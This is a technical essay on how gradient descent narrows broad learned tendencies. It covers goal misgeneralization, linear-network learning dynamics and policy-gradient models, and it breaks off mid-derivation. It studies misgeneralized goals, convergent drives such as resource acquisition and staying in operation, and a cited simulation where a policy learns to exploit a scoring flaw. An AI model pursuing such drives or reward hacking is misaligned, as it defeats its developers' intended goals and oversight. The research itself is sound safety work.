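# Why a broad learned tendency narrows only where training penalizes it

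## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Neural networks often learn a tendency that helps during training and then apply it where it no longer helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a network that controls the player) to open chests in a maze game where each key opens one chest and is then gone. The agent received reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that went after keys did well, because there was nearly always a chest nearby. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

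One explanation is that key-gathering never lowered reward during training. This rests on the general claim that gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks, narrows an overly broad tendency only if training includes situations where the tendency is penalized. If the claim is right, correct rewards are not enough, and developers also have to include situations where the unwanted behavior lowers reward. For some tendencies, such as acquiring resources, those situations may be rare.

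### How training changes a network

A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score. In supervised learning, the score is a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and a reward function assigns points to the results, so higher is better. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many times. The reinforcement learning version makes actions more likely if they earned more points than average and less likely if they earned fewer.

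What matters most here is that the step is a sum. Call a kind of situation a context if its input differs enough from other inputs for the network to respond to it differently. Mazes with few keys are one context and mazes with many keys are another. If context $c$ makes up a share $p(c)$ of training and $L_c$ is the average loss within it, then

$$\nabla L = \sum_c p(c)\,\nabla L_c .$$

Every context in training contributes a term to the training update, in proportion to how common it is. All the terms act on the same weights, so a tendency learned in one context can spread to others. It would not spread in a learner that stored a separate table entry for each state. Such schemes treat the values of different states independently, which limits how far predictions can generalize to new observations (Lyle, 2022). In a network, an update that strengthens key-gathering in one maze will usually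 strengthen it in mazes that were not part of training.

A broad heuristic is a learned tendency that a network applies across many contexts because it worked well in many of them. A context penalizes the heuristic, and is a failing context for it, if acting on the heuristic there produces a higher loss or a lower reward than the available alternative. This can happen without any punishment. For example, the maze agent loses no points for collecting extra keys, but collecting them delays the chests, and the usual reward formula counts later rewards for less.

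### Rewarded, neutral, penalized, absent

A context can stand in four relations to a tendency, and they do quite different things to the weights.

In contexts where the tendency gets more reward than the alternative, updates strengthen it there and, because the weights are shared, in other contexts too. Training in mazes with scarce keys strengthened key-gathering in this way.

A neutral context is one where the tendency and its alternative score the same. For example, picking up a spare key that lies directly on the path to a chest neither raises nor lowers the score. Updates from such a context push in neither direction on average, but behavior there can still change because updates from other contexts keep moving the shared weights. Reinforcement learning can also amplify whatever lean the network had at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a task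 with two equally rewarded ways of completing it, and the one that is more likely at the start can become more dominant during learning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) has an exact way to keep these accounts, taken from the Price equation of evolutionary biology. Give every possible answer a fixed trait score $s$, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the average trait level is then

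$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

Suppose half of a model's answers show the trait, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the rest by 0.9. The covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.05, and the trait rises from 50% to 55%. The equation holds regardless of why those answers became more likely, so a trait that isn't itself rewarded will still rise if it tends to accompany something that is. In the paper's toy setting, the rewards stay fixed while the set of answers with the trait varies, so the trait can follow a different path in each case even though the reward curve is the same.

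When a tendency fails in some contexts, training updates there weaken it. Because the weights are shared, these updates at first also weaken it in contexts where it is rewarded, and updates from those contexts strengthen it again. The network can do well in both kinds of context only by responding to some input that distinguishes them, such as the number of keys in view. Differentiation is the change from applying a tendency everywhere to applying it only in some contexts. If no input distinguishes the contexts, gradient descent can only find a compromise.

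A context absent from training contributes nothing to the training loss, so the network's behavior there depends on weights that other contexts shaped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of the weights that perform equally well in training but differently afterwards. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases (a network's built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting weights. In one of the paper's games, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes long enough to include stretches without monsters did not do this.

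### Two strengths of the claim

In its strict form, the claim is that a broad learned tendency doesn't narrow unless training includes a context where it fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) provide terms that make this precise for reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A proxy goal, such as "collect keys" when the intended goal is "open chests", calls for the same behavior as the intended goal in most training situations but not in all possible ones. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a single maze. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy can score worse than pursuing the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. They observe that such a level therefore never provides a training signal against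 pursuing the proxy optimally.

In its weaker and probably more useful practical form, the claim is that narrowing is slow or incomplete if failing contexts are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about incomplete narrowing. Their setup scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, makes distinguishing levels a share $\alpha$ of training, and assumes that training ends at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training can therefore stop at that policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, as when one level in a thousand is distinguishing and the tolerance is one in a hundred. The theorem shows only that this is possible. It leaves out inductive bias, and gradient descent might well find a better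 policy within the same tolerance.

A model with three weights shows how the two forms are related and where the strict one fails. A tendency has strength $w + a$ in context A and $w + b$ in context B, so $w$ is shared, and the loss is the squared distance from a target strength. All weights start at zero, and training at first covers only A, with a target of 1. Gradient descent raises $w$ and $a$ equally until each reaches one half, which gives the tendency half strength in B without any training there. If B is then added to training with a target of 0, the weights settle at $w = 1/3$, $a = 2/3$, $b = -1/3$, and the tendency has full strength in A and none in B. If only one example in a thousand comes from B, the weights settle at the same values, but this takes hundreds of times longer than with equal shares, and stopping early leaves the tendency partly broad.

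If training instead starts from $w = 1$ and $a = b = 0$, the tendency is at full strength in both contexts. Training only in A then changes nothing, because the error is already zero, as the strict form requires. But many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Even a little weight decay makes the weights drift to roughly $w = a = 1/2$, and the tendency in B falls to about half strength even though no context ever penalized it. The strict form therefore holds for the signal that training contexts supply, but in at least this case it is false as a claim about everything a training run does to a network. How often real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

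### Narrowing, limited spread and removal

The run that began from zero and the run with weight decay end at practically the same weights. In the first run, the tendency never grew beyond half strength in B, while in the second it had full strength there and lost some of it. Only the second run shows narrowing, and the first shows limited spread. A researcher who tested only the finished networks could not tell the two apart, so evidence about narrowing has to include measurements of the tendency in the relevant context both before and after the change. An experiment that teaches a network something new in one setting, and finds that it stays there, is evidence about spread.

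Something other than a training penalty can limit how far a learned tendency spreads. One such limit is an always-present cue, an input feature that accompanies every training example of a behavior and can become a condition for it. In the three-weight model, $a$ is the weight on such a cue, and it absorbed half of the learning. Other cues may absorb less, or nothing. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions from training in English and then also followed them in French. They suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". To the extent that this is true, training favors broad tendencies by default.

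Narrowing a tendency also doesn't remove it. Another of Shah and colleagues' games rewards an agent for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared the trees from most copies of its environment, and then received almost no reward for a long stretch. By the end of training, it had almost no inclination to chop when six or fewer trees remained, but a strong one when there were seven or more. A tendency should persist like this whenever some contexts still reward it, because those rewards keep reinforcing it. So if a behavior disappears from the contexts a developer penalized, that is weak evidence that it is gone from the network.

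### Goal misgeneralization and convergent drives

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. It differs from an ordinary breakdown because the system remains competent. Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended task and that its behavior fit some other goal, but not that the network represent a goal internally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the failure can occur even when developers have specified the goal perfectly. The key-gathering agent, which earned points only for chests, fits that description. Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites, which are training varied enough to produce robust capabilities and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Both are common, and neither guarantees the failure. The claim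 about penalties matters because it suggests a remedy, which is to train in situations where pursuing the proxy is penalized. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy assumes developers can train on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, once those levels have been identified, and that the reward there reliably favors the intended goal.

A convergent drive is a tendency, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, that helps with most goals an agent could have. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chances of achieving a wide range of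 final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers dispute how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but perhaps limited predictive use.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments concern agents that work out what would serve their goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Filing a tax return serves many human goals, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it. The claim about penalties concerns a learned tendency that is closer to a drive in this sense. Ngo and colleagues note that many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquisition as a goal in its own right. An agent with a broad heuristic may then keep acquiring resources when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, as the maze agent did with its surplus keys, whereas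 an agent that calculates can stop. If acquisition is rewarded in most training tasks and penalized in very few, the practical form of the claim implies that gradient descent will narrow the tendency late, partially, or only in the few contexts where it was penalized.

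## What exact theory of linear networks shows

Theorists can calculate when each distinction will appear during the training of a deep linear network. Such a network has two or more layers of weights but lacks the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers, so its output is the input multiplied by several matrices in turn. It can't compute anything a single linear layer couldn't, but its learning is still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) counts it among the solvable models that keep many hallmark behaviors of deep learning.

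### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyze a network that learns facts about living things, using a method that goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the desired output lists its properties, such as that it can fly. The network multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W^1$ and the result by a second matrix $W^2$. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights according to

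$$\tau \frac{d}{dt} W^1 = W^{2T}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2 W^1 \Sigma^x\right), \qquad \tau \frac{d}{dt} W^2 = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2 W^1 \Sigma^x\right) W^{1T}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ measures how strongly each input goes with each output in the training data, $\Sigma^x$ measures how the inputs go with one another, and $\tau$ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network doesn't yet reproduce. Each layer's equation multiplies the bracket by the other layer's weights, so if both layers start near zero, neither can change quickly until the other has grown.

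A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $\Sigma^{yx}$ into modes. Each mode links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how much of the data the link explains. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode covers what all four have in common, one separates animals from plants, one separates the bird from the fish, and one separates the tree from the flower. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the modes grow independently. The strength $m$ of each mode, starting from $m_0$, obeys

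$$\tau \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s - m), \qquad m(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/m_0}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while $m$ is tiny, fast in the middle, and slow again near $s$. The time a mode needs to get from a small strength $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its final value is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a mode with $s = 1$ takes about $7\tau$ to learn and a mode with $s = 0.05$ takes about $78\tau$. The weak mode's delay comes from depth, since the learning time in a single-layer network is $\tau \ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which gives about $7\tau$ and $4\tau$ for the same two modes.

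*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the network's output appears constant between transitions while the next mode grows from a very small size. This wait grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale, and the transition is short by comparison. Real training estimates each step from a random batch of examples. In the simulations of *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), this randomness made the modes take longer to learn but did not change their order.

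### Why the broad response comes first

Broad distinctions have large singular values because they involve many items and many properties. In the four-item example, the singular values are in the ratio $\sqrt{7} : \sqrt{3} : 1 : 1$, with the common mode first and the animal-plant mode second. For data that follow a branching tree, Saxe and colleagues find that the learning time at each level rises with the square root of the number of categories at that level. If two levels add the same amount of similarity between items, one with sixteen times as many categories takes roughly four times as long to learn.

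Between transitions, the network makes systematic mistakes, which can be large. In the example, 1 means that a property is present and 0 that it is absent. If the modes arrive strictly one after another, the common mode raises the prediction that a salmon can fly to 1/4, because one item in four flies. The animal-plant mode raises it to 1/2, because one animal in two flies. The prediction returns to 0 only when the bird-fish mode contributes −1/2. Although the training data included the fact that salmon don't fly from the start, the error on it grew because gradient descent reduces the total error, and treating animals alike was the quickest way to do that. Children go through similar phases, such as believing that worms have bones.

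The common mode can dominate even when the training data includes contexts where the tendency is wrong from the start. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear networks with a bias term, which acts like an input that is always on. If the data is suitably symmetric, such a network first learns the average of the desired outputs and ignores the input. For example, if a tendency is right in 95% of training examples (target 1) and wrong in the rest (target 0), the network first learns to output about 0.95 everywhere. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, also went through such a phase.

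If the data contain no trace of a distinction, then $s = 0$ in the growth equation, and nothing makes the corresponding mode grow. If canaries and salmon both appear in training but share every recorded property, any small bird-fish mode present at the start shrinks toward zero, because it only adds error. If an input feature never appears in training, so that its value is always zero, the weights attached to it don't change. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the set of directions in which the weights don't change a frozen subspace, and finds it in both shallow and deep linear networks. The second case includes a failing context that is absent from training and that the network could recognize only by a feature unique to that context.

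A failing context may be present in the data and still be too small or too noisy to produce a correction. Saxe and colleagues embed a category in random noise and find a threshold below which the network doesn't learn it at all. By their formula, with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal as strong as the noise, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties is above the threshold, and one of 30 items sharing 40 properties is just below it.

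The same theory also shows that a tendency's spread can be limited without penalizing that tendency. Suppose the network learns a new fact about the canary by adjusting only the weights from its hidden layer to the new output. The fact then spreads to other items in proportion to how similar their internal representations are to the canary's. When the network has learned only the common mode, the fact spreads at full strength to all four items. Once it has also learned the animal-plant mode, the fact still reaches the salmon at full strength but the oak at only 0.21. After the bird-fish mode, the figures are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Training never penalized the new fact for the oak. The fact spreads less to the oak because the network had already learned, for other reasons, to tell animals from plants.

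### A rare failing context

That theory begins with small weights, whereas the claim about narrowing concerns a tendency that a network already has. A one-layer model is enough to show the effect of rarity in that case. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let the output be $a + b \cdot c$, where $c = 1$ in the failing context and $c = 0$ everywhere else. Here $a$ is the strength of the broad tendency and $b$ is a correction that applies only in the failing context. The correct output is 1 when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$. If the failing context makes up a share $p$ of training, then

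$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(a+b)^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -p\,(a+b).$$

Training starts with the tendency fully broad, at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The correction $b$ has an effect only in the failing context, so only that context can change it, at a rate proportional to $p$. If $a$ stays at 1, the solution is $b = -(1 - e^{-pt})$, which reaches half its final value of −1 at time $(\ln 2)/p$. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) training steps.

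In fact $a$ moves too. At $p = 10\%$ it dips to about 0.92 before the ordinary contexts pull it back up. This shortens the time to complete half the narrowing at $p = 10\%$ from about 7 units to a little over 6, but barely affects the rarer cases.

Narrowing takes longer in a deeper network. If $b$ is the product of two weights and starts at a size of 0.001, it grows at a rate that depends on its current size, as in the mode equation, and half the narrowing takes about $3.45/p$.

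| Share of training in the failing context | Time to half the narrowing, one layer | Time to half the narrowing, product of two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 35 |
| 1% | 69 | 345 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 3,453 |
| 0 | never | never |

A more severe penalty can make up for a less frequent one, unless the failing context never appears in training ($p = 0$). If errors in that context count ten times as much, $b$ moves ten times as fast, so a tenfold penalty in one example per thousand has about the same effect as an ordinary penalty in one per hundred.

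### What weight decay does to the tendency

Weight decay weakens every weight, whether or not training penalizes it, but in the one-layer model it doesn't make the tendency selective. With $p = 0$ and decay of strength $\lambda$, gradient descent minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(a^2 + b^2)$, which gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and $b = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, decay shrinks the tendency slightly, to a strength of 0.99 in both the ordinary context and the failing one.

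When the failing context is present but rare, decay hinders the correction by pulling it back toward zero while the rare penalties push it away. The two balance at $b = -pa/(p+\lambda)$, which leaves a fraction $\lambda/(p+\lambda)$ of the tendency in the failing context however long training lasts. Half of the tendency remains if $p$ equals $\lambda$, and 91% remains if $p$ is a tenth of $\lambda$.

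Decay can also undo an exception that the network learned earlier. Suppose that $b$ has reached −1 and the failing context then disappears from the data. Without decay, the exception lasts indefinitely because $b$ now lies in the frozen subspace. Decay shrinks $b$ at rate $\lambda$, and the tendency becomes broad again. *Minnorm training* (2018) shows both effects in linear networks with too little data to determine all their weights. Ordinary gradient descent left the initial weights in the frozen directions unchanged, while a training method that favors small weights removed them. Those weights were random and hurt performance, so removing them helped, but a learned exception in the same directions would disappear in the same way.

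### When a cue is always present

The three-weight model described earlier seems to contradict this, because weight decay halved the tendency there in a context that training never penalized. In $a + b \cdot c$ the ordinary context is just the absence of a marker, but in the three-weight model it had a marker of its own. An always-present cue of this kind produces the main theoretical exception to the claim about penalties.

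Suppose that every training example contains a cue of strength $k$, so that the output is $a + bk$ and the target is always 1. Write $e = 1 - a - bk$ for the error. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = k\,e.$$

The weight on the cue always grows $k$ times as fast as the general weight. If both start at zero, then $b = ka$ throughout. Training stops when $a + k^2 a = 1$, and removing the cue leaves a response of

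$$a = \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

That is one half at $k = 1$ and one tenth at $k = 3$. The tendency ends up much narrower than it needed to be, although no example penalized it. The general weight and the cue both contribute to the correct output, and a stronger cue contributes more of it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals overshadowing, and something like it appears in language models when the same instruction accompanies every fine-tuning example.

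When the weights start at zero, this is limited spread. A little weight decay turns it into narrowing, as in the three-weight model. If training starts from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, decay gradually moves weight from $a$ to $b$, because producing the response with both needs smaller weights overall. The response without the cue follows $(1 + k^2 e^{-\lambda t})/(1 + k^2)$, while the response with the cue stays close to 1. At $k = 3$, the tendency without the cue falls from full strength to one tenth, again with no penalty on the tendency.

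One limit of this exception is that the cue must be present in every example. If just 1% of examples lack it and still reward the tendency, then without decay $a$ returns to 1. At $k = 3$, half of that recovery takes about 77 time units, so a few cue-free examples restore breadth about as slowly as a few failing examples would remove it.

The result also depends on how the input represents the contexts. Suppose the weights start at zero and training includes an ordinary context but not a second one. If the input marks the ordinary context with 0 and the other with 1, the tendency carries over to the other context at full strength. If each context has its own marker, as in the three-weight model, it carries over at half strength. If the markers are −1 and +1, it doesn't carry over at all. In a large network, these features come from earlier training and nobody chooses them, so it is hard to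 predict which case applies.

In some linear networks, the size of the initial weights determines whether credit is shared. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own separate chain of two weights. With large initial weights, such a network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights on the features, which is the sharing solution above. With very small initial weights, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example, that solution gives all the credit to the cue if $k$ is above 1 and none if $k$ is below 1. The network would then not respond without the cue if the cue's strength were 3, and the tendency would stay fully broad if it were 0.5.

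Nonlinear networks can be just as one-sided in the features they use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. So a tendency may depend almost entirely on an always-present cue if that cue is the simplest feature available. The same bias toward simple features keeps the tendency broad if the simplest one is shared by many contexts.

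### Nonlinear networks and shared features

Ordinary networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, most simply the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the account of stage-by-stage learning to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. The number of units the solution needs (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) grows from stage to stage. Their analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks, but simulations of many deeper ones show the same stages. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) adds theory for the first stage in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues also report that large random starting weights generally remove the plateaus, that tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in general, and that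 linear networks whose modes are all equally strong learn them all together.

The closest theoretical match to the question of narrowing is a task whose right answer depends on context. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave a ReLU network an item and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties held in every context, and others in only one. The researchers found a linear network with switchable pathways that reproduces the ReLU network's learning curve. One pathway is active in all contexts and learns the average response. The other three, each active in two of the three contexts, learn what is left over. No neuron serves only one context, so each of these pathways produces some wrong outputs, which the others have to cancel.

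Jarvis and colleagues show that this arrangement reduces the loss faster than any alternative available to the network. This fits the bias toward shared representations that *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) found in networks with fixed switches. With four and five contexts, the pathways were active in all contexts but one, so sharing increased with the number of contexts. In a network with a second hidden layer, the common pathway formed at around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the contextual ones only at around epoch 12,000. An exception in such a network consists of several shared parts that cancel in one context. The broad response is still present, and the exception holds only while the parts continue to cancel.

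Does a network keep contexts apart when training gives it no reason to? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a network that sees squares and circles in red and blue. They compare the direction that separates squares from circles among red items with the same direction among blue items. In their two-layer linear network, the cosine of the angle between the two directions ends at

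$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_y$ measures how much the effect of shape on the desired output depends on color, relative to the effect of shape alone, and $\nu_x$ measures the same thing in the input. If both are one quarter, the result is 0.6. If the desired output never requires shape to count differently in the two colors, then $\nu_y = 0$ and the directions coincide exactly, however different red and blue items look. This is a version of the strict claim for internal representations. It weakens in ReLU networks, where alignment depends less on the desired outputs and more on the inputs. Such a network may keep two contexts partly separate just because they look different.

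The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a recent alternative to plain gradient descent that was used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that all its directions have equal size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes a simplified version under which the network learns all modes at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. This removes much of the delay in learning weak distinctions but doesn't help with absent ones, because those directions have no signal to rescale.

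The choice of algorithm also changes how far learning spreads. In one experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a hidden layer, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the common rule and applied it correctly to the other 35. The one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but did poorly on the rest. In another experiment, every image of a handwritten digit also contained a bright pixel whose position gave away the answer. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, and the one trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit. The Muon network did worse on images without the pixel, but it did better once the pixel was made bright enough. How much a network relies on an always-present cue therefore depends on both the data and the algorithm.

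### Starting from pretrained weights

Developers usually fine-tune a network that has already learned a great deal, and Saxe and colleagues warn that their solutions don't describe learning in that case. The layers may start unbalanced and the modes entangled. Some newer theory covers this case, so far mostly for diagonal linear networks.

Anguita and colleagues derive which solution fine-tuning selects when several fit the new data. In effect, fine-tuning penalizes the weight on each feature, and the penalty is usually smaller for features that carried weight in pretraining, so they supply more of the response. In the earlier example, a cue of strength 3 left the general feature with one tenth of the full response. If pretraining has made the penalty on the general feature one ninth of the penalty on the cue, and both penalties rise with the square of the weight, the general feature keeps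 one half. The size of the reduction depends on the initial weights. Anguita and colleagues identify four regimes, and in two of them pretraining has no influence on the solution. They found that the same initialization settings also affected generalization in image classifiers and in small transformers (the architecture behind language models) doing modular arithmetic.

Their model resets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, so it describes the reuse of features and not the survival of a behavior. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) instead starts from the pretrained function itself, which is closer to the case of a tendency that already exists. The one-layer illustration gives a rough idea of what this changes. If the tendency begins fine-tuning at strength $a_0$, only the remaining error $1 - a_0$ is left to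 divide between the general weight and the cue, and the response without the cue ends at

$$a = a_0 + \frac{1 - a_0}{1 + k^2}.$$

With $k = 3$ and $a_0 = 0.8$, the result is 0.82 instead of 0.1. A cue that would have taken over most of a new tendency has almost no effect on one that is nearly complete before the cue appears. Weight decay gradually removes this protection, because with small $\lambda$ the weights drift toward the same $1/(1+k^2)$ from any starting point. Covering half the distance takes about $0.7/\lambda$ time units, though, and a short fine-tuning run may end well before then.

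## What theory of reward training shows

In the linear models, every training example came with the correct output, so even one example from a failing context showed the model the right response. Reinforcement learning gives a network less information. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual loop for language models, in which the policy writes answers to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The reward model scores only the answers the policy wrote, so a policy that always acts on a tendency never receives a score for the alternative.

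### A shared tendency under policy gradients

In the simplest case, the policy has two options in each context, which are to act on the tendency or to take the alternative. Let the probability of acting on it in context $x$ be

$$\pi_x = \sigma(\theta + \phi_x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

All contexts share $\theta$, while $\phi_x$ has an effect only in context $x$. Their sum is the log-odds of acting on the tendency in context $x$, so a sum of 0 means a 50% probability and 4.6 means 99%. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the average reward for acting on the tendency in context $x$ minus the average reward for the alternative. In a failing context, $\Delta(x)$ is negative.

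A policy-gradient algorithm raises the log-probability of whatever the policy did, in proportion to the reward. With probability $\pi$ the policy acts on the tendency, which changes the log-odds by $(1-\pi)$ times the reward $r_1$. With probability $1-\pi$ it takes the alternative, which changes them by $-\pi$ times the reward $r_0$. The average change is $\pi(1-\pi)(r_1 - r_0)$. If context $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of training, then

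$$\frac{d\phi_x}{dt} = p(x)\,\pi_x(1-\pi_x)\,\Delta(x), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_x p(x)\,\pi_x(1-\pi_x)\,\Delta(x).$$

The parts of this illustrative model have published counterparts. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives the rule for any number of actions in a single task. Each action's parameter changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. With two actions, the advantage of acting on the tendency is $(1-\pi)\Delta$, so the paper's formula agrees with this model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for language models, with a term called a kernel that determines how much an update on one prompt changes the answers to another. In the two-option model, the kernel is 1 between different contexts, because every update to $\theta$ applies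 in full to all of them, and 2 between a context and itself, because $\phi_x$ adds an equal update there.

### Growth in contexts outside training

If a context is absent from training, then $p(x) = 0$ and $\phi_x$ never changes, but the probability of the tendency there still changes with $\theta$. So if the gains across training outweigh the losses, the tendency grows even in contexts that training never included.

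How much the tendency grows in untrained contexts depends on how many contexts are used in training. Suppose the tendency starts at 1% everywhere and training raises it to 99% in the training contexts. With a single training context, $\theta$ and $\phi_x$ receive identical updates, so each supplies half of the rise in log-odds, and the tendency in an untrained context ends at 50%. With ten equally common contexts that all reward the tendency equally, $\theta$ changes ten times as fast as any one $\phi_x$ and supplies ten elevenths of the rise, so the tendency in an untrained context ends at about 98%.

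The sum can also be negative, in which case $\theta$ falls and the tendency weakens even in contexts where training never penalized it. This is consistent with the claim about penalties, because the losses still have to occur somewhere in training, but they can occur in a different context from the one where the tendency weakens.

### Why a near-certain tendency responds slowly

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ equals 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. A penalty of the same size therefore changes the weights about 25 times more slowly when the tendency's probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. A given change in log-odds also changes the probability less at 0.99, by the same factor, so the probability starts to fall about 640 times more slowly, and at exactly 1 the penalty changes neither the weights nor the probability.

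The slowdown happens because the policy rarely tries the alternative. If it writes eight answers to a prompt and each shows the tendency with probability 0.99, all eight will show it 92% of the time. Comparing their scores then gives no information about how an answer without the tendency would have scored.

If only $\phi_x$ moves, the time it takes to bring the tendency down to 50% is

$$t = \frac{o + 2\ln o - 1/o}{p(x)\,|\Delta(x)|}, \qquad o = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

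where $o$ is the starting odds. If the context makes up all of training and the penalty is 1, this takes 13 time units from a probability of 90%, 108 from 99%, and about 1,000 from 99.9%.

Some algorithms reduce this effect. GRPO compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, and usually divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. That spread is small when the alternative is rare. If nothing else affects the score and the groups are very large, the factor of 25 shrinks to 5. The reduction is smaller with small groups because most of them don't contain the alternative.

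A behavior can also persist long after a better alternative exists. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy that can complete tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, which always works. When exploiting starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to be honest. Longer training then shifts it to the exploit, because honesty still earns 0.2 less reward on average. A developer who stopped training while the policy was still honest could easily mistake that behavior for the end point. When the simulation used small samples instead of exact averages, some runs that had looked safe found the exploit early by chance and adopted it.

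### Rare penalties and common rewards

Those times assume that $\theta$ is constant, but ordinary contexts keep raising it. In the squared-error model of the previous section, an ordinary context stopped pushing $\theta$ up once the output was correct. Here the probability never reaches 1, so a context that rewards the tendency always keeps pushing $\theta$ up slightly.

Let an ordinary context A reward the tendency by 1 and a failing context B penalize it by 1, and let B make up a share $q$ of training. The log-odds $z_B$ in the failing context change at the rate

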